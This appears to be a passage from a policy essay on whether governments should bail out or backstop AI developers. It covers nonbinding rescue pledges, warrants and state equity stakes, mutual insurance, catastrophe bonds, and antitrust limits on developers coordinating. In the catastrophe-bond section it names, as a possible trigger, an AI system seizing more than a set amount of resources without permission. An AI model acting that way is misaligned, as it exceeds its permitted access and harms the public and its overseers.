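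None of this would bind anyone. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* reports that the resolution states the opinion of the House and that Casar wants a vote on it early in the next Congress. Its practical value is that members who voted for it would find a later rescue more embarrassing. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the Obama administration suffered for years because voters thought it had saved the bankers and abandoned everyone else, so the embarrassment could do political harm. But when deciding on a rescue, politicians will weigh that harm against the damage from a crash that is already happening.

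Turning the promise into a statute would help only a little, because a later Congress could repeal it. Officials can also move quickly to use even a narrow exception, as they did to rescue Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023. A badly designed prohibition could also do harm. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many firms. Under that rule, a developer could get such a loan if the whole industry failed but not if it failed alone, which rewards developers for taking the same risks as their rivals.

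The resolution also leaves room for the kind of support that developers are most likely to seek. It opposes rescuing "insolvent" firms, but a government would sign a liability backstop while the developer was healthy. It also asks for help for harmed Americans, which could include payments to accident victims. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that public support has already begun, through direct investment, tax credits and government purchasing. Most of that is ordinary industrial policy rather than a bailout in the usual sense, and a pledge not to rescue insolvent firms would not restrict it.

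Scherer answers the arguments for a rescue before anyone makes them. He sorts them into claims that a company is too important to lose and claims that it deserves help. Against the first kind, he notes that Nvidia and Alphabet together employ about 230,000 people, fewer than General Motors did in 2008. He also argues that chatbots are too unreliable for military use, but that is a weak reason to expect officials to refuse a rescue. His own report describes the American military using Claude to rank targets in the war with Iran, and officials feel pressure to save what they have come to rely on, even if relying on it was unwise.

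He calls generative AI a "money incinerator" when discussing whether the companies deserve help. Anthropic's accounts have since weakened that claim. Townhall reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of only $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its reported net loss was $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for shares it had promised to investors. Profitable developers would be less likely to need a rescue from weak sales and more likely to need one only after an accident.

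A promise not to rescue is most believable when the government would lose little by keeping it, and a reserve also helps by reducing that loss. In the earlier example, where all three firms failed at once and each rescue cost 5, the government saved two because that gave it 28 at a cost of 10. With a reserve worth 20, it would do better to let all three fail, since saving two would leave it with only 18 after costs. If only two had failed, it would still save one, unless the reserve could add to what the surviving developer provided.

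### Taking payment in shares

Governments that give support can ask for part of the company in return. In 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury put about $205 billion into some 700 banks and also took warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Warrants to buy 10 million shares at $20 each would be worth $300 million if the share price recovered to $50, and nothing if it stayed below $20.

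The warrants from that programme brought in about $8 billion, and the way the Treasury sold them affected the price. A panel Congress set up to oversee the rescue estimated that the first eleven small banks to buy back their warrants paid about two-thirds of what they were worth. Goldman Sachs then paid $1.1 billion for its own. JPMorgan and the Treasury did not agree on a price, so the Treasury auctioned JPMorgan's warrants for about $950 million. In an auction, bidders set the price instead of officials and the company, which is useful when the officials depend on the company.

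After the 2001 attacks, the board that refused United guaranteed loans to several other airlines and took warrants for about a third of America West. It made a profit of a few hundred million dollars on the programme, even though one borrower, ATA, defaulted. The profit shows that the public can share in a recovery, but it does not prove that the terms were fair, because the government could have lost far more than it earned.

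Warrants suit a rescue better than a liability backstop. In a rescue, the government gets them when the share price is low and gains if the company recovers. A backstop pays out after a catastrophe, when the developer's shares have probably collapsed, so the warrants would be worth least when the government needed the money. They would also be a poor way to charge for the risk the government takes on, because their value rises with swings in the share price, and a company with a steady share price can still have a model that endangers the public.

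The second Trump administration has already taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It did so without specific approval from Congress. The largest stake is about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, for $8.9 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of that was grant money the government had already awarded but not paid. The deal with Lithium Americas, a mining developer, comes closest to trading leniency for shares, because the Energy Department agreed to delay loan repayments in return for warrants on 5 percent of the company.

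The idea of giving the government a stake in AI developers has come from the industry. In July, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Mint's *Maybe I should do it* adds that Sam Altman suggested other leading developers give similar stakes to a public fund, so that Americans could share in AI's growth. At the $840 billion valuation that Scherer gives for OpenAI, 5 percent is worth $42 billion, enough to pay a $1 billion annual premium for 42 years.

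Nobody has reported that OpenAI wanted a backstop in exchange. If a government accepted such stakes as payment for one, it would be charging a flat premium, since every developer would hand over the same fraction of its value regardless of risk. The stakes are also so large that officials could feel the public had already been paid, and be less inclined to ask for a yearly premium that rose with risk.

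A shareholding gives the state a reason to protect the company. The direct financial effect is modest, since a government with a 10 percent stake would lose about ten cents in share value for each extra dollar of premium it charged the company. Political pressure probably matters more, because a minister who announced the investment will not want to see it fall. Tad DeHaven of Cato told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and now has a stake in some of the teams. Nvidia would be an awkward case, because Washington decides which chips the company may sell abroad. Trump said in November 2026 that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but didn't want to get sued.

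Officials' private investments create a separate conflict of interest. ProPublica found that 380 of Trump's appointees or their spouses hold shares in Nvidia or have other financial ties to it, and that more than 320 have ties to Alphabet. Ethics rules handle these conflicts one person at a time, but an official's recusal cannot remove a conflict that the state itself has.

Ownership also weakens the government's position in the talks. Shares in a developer that stops operating are worth little, so a government that holds them has more to lose from a refusal. Townhall's article makes the same point about failure with the question of whether a government would let a company it partly owned go under. A government that wanted some of the profits could limit this effect by taking non-voting warrants, giving them to an independent trustee and auctioning them on dates fixed in advance.

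### Private cover that shrinks the public promise

A smaller government backstop leaves developers less to bargain over. One way to shrink the backstop is for developers to own an insurer together. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that such a mutual could also make the industry safer. Insurance creates moral hazard, but an insurer can more than offset it by inspecting its customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to pay when they break the rules.

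He doubts that competing insurers would do it for frontier developers, since insurers in other markets have underpriced risk to win business or helped customers avoid liability through merely formal compliance. The members of one specialist mutual would have reason to watch each other, because they would all share the consequences if a disaster turned the public against the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned people against nuclear power.

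Trout does not expect a mutual insurer to form unless the law requires developers to carry insurance. He prefers a narrow requirement to a broad one with low coverage limits, and he would forbid developers to rely on a pure captive, an insurer wholly owned by the firm it insures, because a captive leaves the risk with the developer. If a developer put $500 million into a captive and bought a $5 billion policy from it, the captive would have only $500 million to pay victims of a $5 billion accident, and the parent company would probably be insolvent.

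Without the ban on captive insurers, developers could meet the legal requirement by moving their own money between accounts, and the government would still face nearly all of the loss. Trout's employer would gain from any requirement to buy insurance, though it did not fund this research.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the industry. In the version AI Frontiers published, investors put cash into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest each year. If a defined disaster happens, the cash pays for the damage. If none happens before the bond ends, the investors get it back. Because the money is already set aside, victims can collect even if the developer is bankrupt. The interest each developer pays would depend on an independent index of its safety practices.

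The proposal estimates that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want to be paid four to six times that on top, or 10 to 14 percent in all. At those rates, five developers each spending $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Regulation and experience might raise the total to between $3 billion and $5 billion within a few years, but even $5 billion is only a quarter of a $20 billion industry pool.

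The bonds are expensive relative to how much they reduce the government's commitment. The developer in the earlier example had a 2 percent chance each year of a $20 billion loss and a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion loss, so covering its losses above $10 billion cost the government an expected $1.1 billion a year. A $5 billion bond that paid for losses between $10 billion and $15 billion would reduce that by $150 million. By the same pricing method, investors would want between $750 million and $1.05 billion a year, five to seven times the expected loss. The developer would much rather pay the government $150 million, and it could fairly argue that a state can bear rare losses more cheaply than a hedge fund. The extra money buys a smaller public commitment and a price that the developer's lobbyists cannot change.

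Choosing the bond's trigger would also involve compromises. If the bond paid only after a court awarded damages, victims could wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of resources without permission, would release the money faster but might not match the harm. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

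### When developers may act together

A mutual would bring the largest developers together to discuss risk, prices and terms. The clubs that refused to guarantee tankers in 1994 were also mutuals, but the Coast Guard could do without them because other insurers took the business. If the law required every developer to insure through one mutual, there would be no other insurer to turn to, and a refusal by the mutual would be a refusal by the whole industry.

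American antitrust law limits what the members could do with that opportunity, but it lets companies lobby together. In a 1961 case about railway companies that had campaigned for laws against their competitors in trucking, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid joint efforts to persuade the government, even when the aim is to hurt a rival. Developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for free cover and pay for advertisements supporting the request.

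Developers could not legally stop work together to get lenient backstop terms. The leading case, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), involved about a hundred Washington lawyers who regularly defended poor criminal defendants. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the rate went up. Within two weeks the courts were close to breaking down, and the city raised the rate to $35 for all work. The lawyers said they were making a political protest, but the Supreme Court ruled that they had fixed prices, and that it did not matter whether the old rate had been too low or whether their customer was a government.

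An agreement among developers to withhold their models until the government cut its premium would be close to what the lawyers did, since the developers would also be refusing to supply a customer except on common terms. A court might have to decide whether the premium counted as part of the price of their services, because the developers would be paying it rather than receiving it.

Antitrust law prohibits agreements between firms, but not similar decisions that each firm makes independently. If one developer announced that it would not serve the government without cover, and the others each decided to do the same, they would probably not be breaking the law. Something similar happened with swine flu vaccine in 1976, when Merrell broke off talks and the other manufacturers followed. Antitrust law therefore makes the most expensive outcome in the three-firm example less likely but does not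 rule it out, because firms that can watch one another can sometimes act alike without an agreement.

Enforcement is also slow. The lawyers got their raise in two weeks, but the Supreme Court didn't rule until more than six years later. The federal government can sue companies that overcharge it for three times its losses, but the officials who would bring the case work for an administration that may still need those companies.

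A 1945 law largely exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust rules where states regulate it, but the rules still apply to boycotts. A mutual could therefore lawfully set its members' premiums, as it is meant to, but could not organise a refusal to serve the government. Congress could reinforce this limit by barring the mutual from any negotiation over the public layer and putting a government observer on its board.

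The antitrust waiver that Dario Amodei requested for safety conversations would need the same care. Developers may need to share test results or agree to delay a dangerous release, and antitrust law could make them hesitate. The waiver could cover those subjects and exclude premiums, retentions and the supply of models to the government. It would still be hard to tell whether developers had agreed to a delay for safety or to win better terms, since customers would see the same delay either way. The waiver could require developers to give the government their reasons in writing before they paused and forbid them to discuss backstop terms until they resumed.
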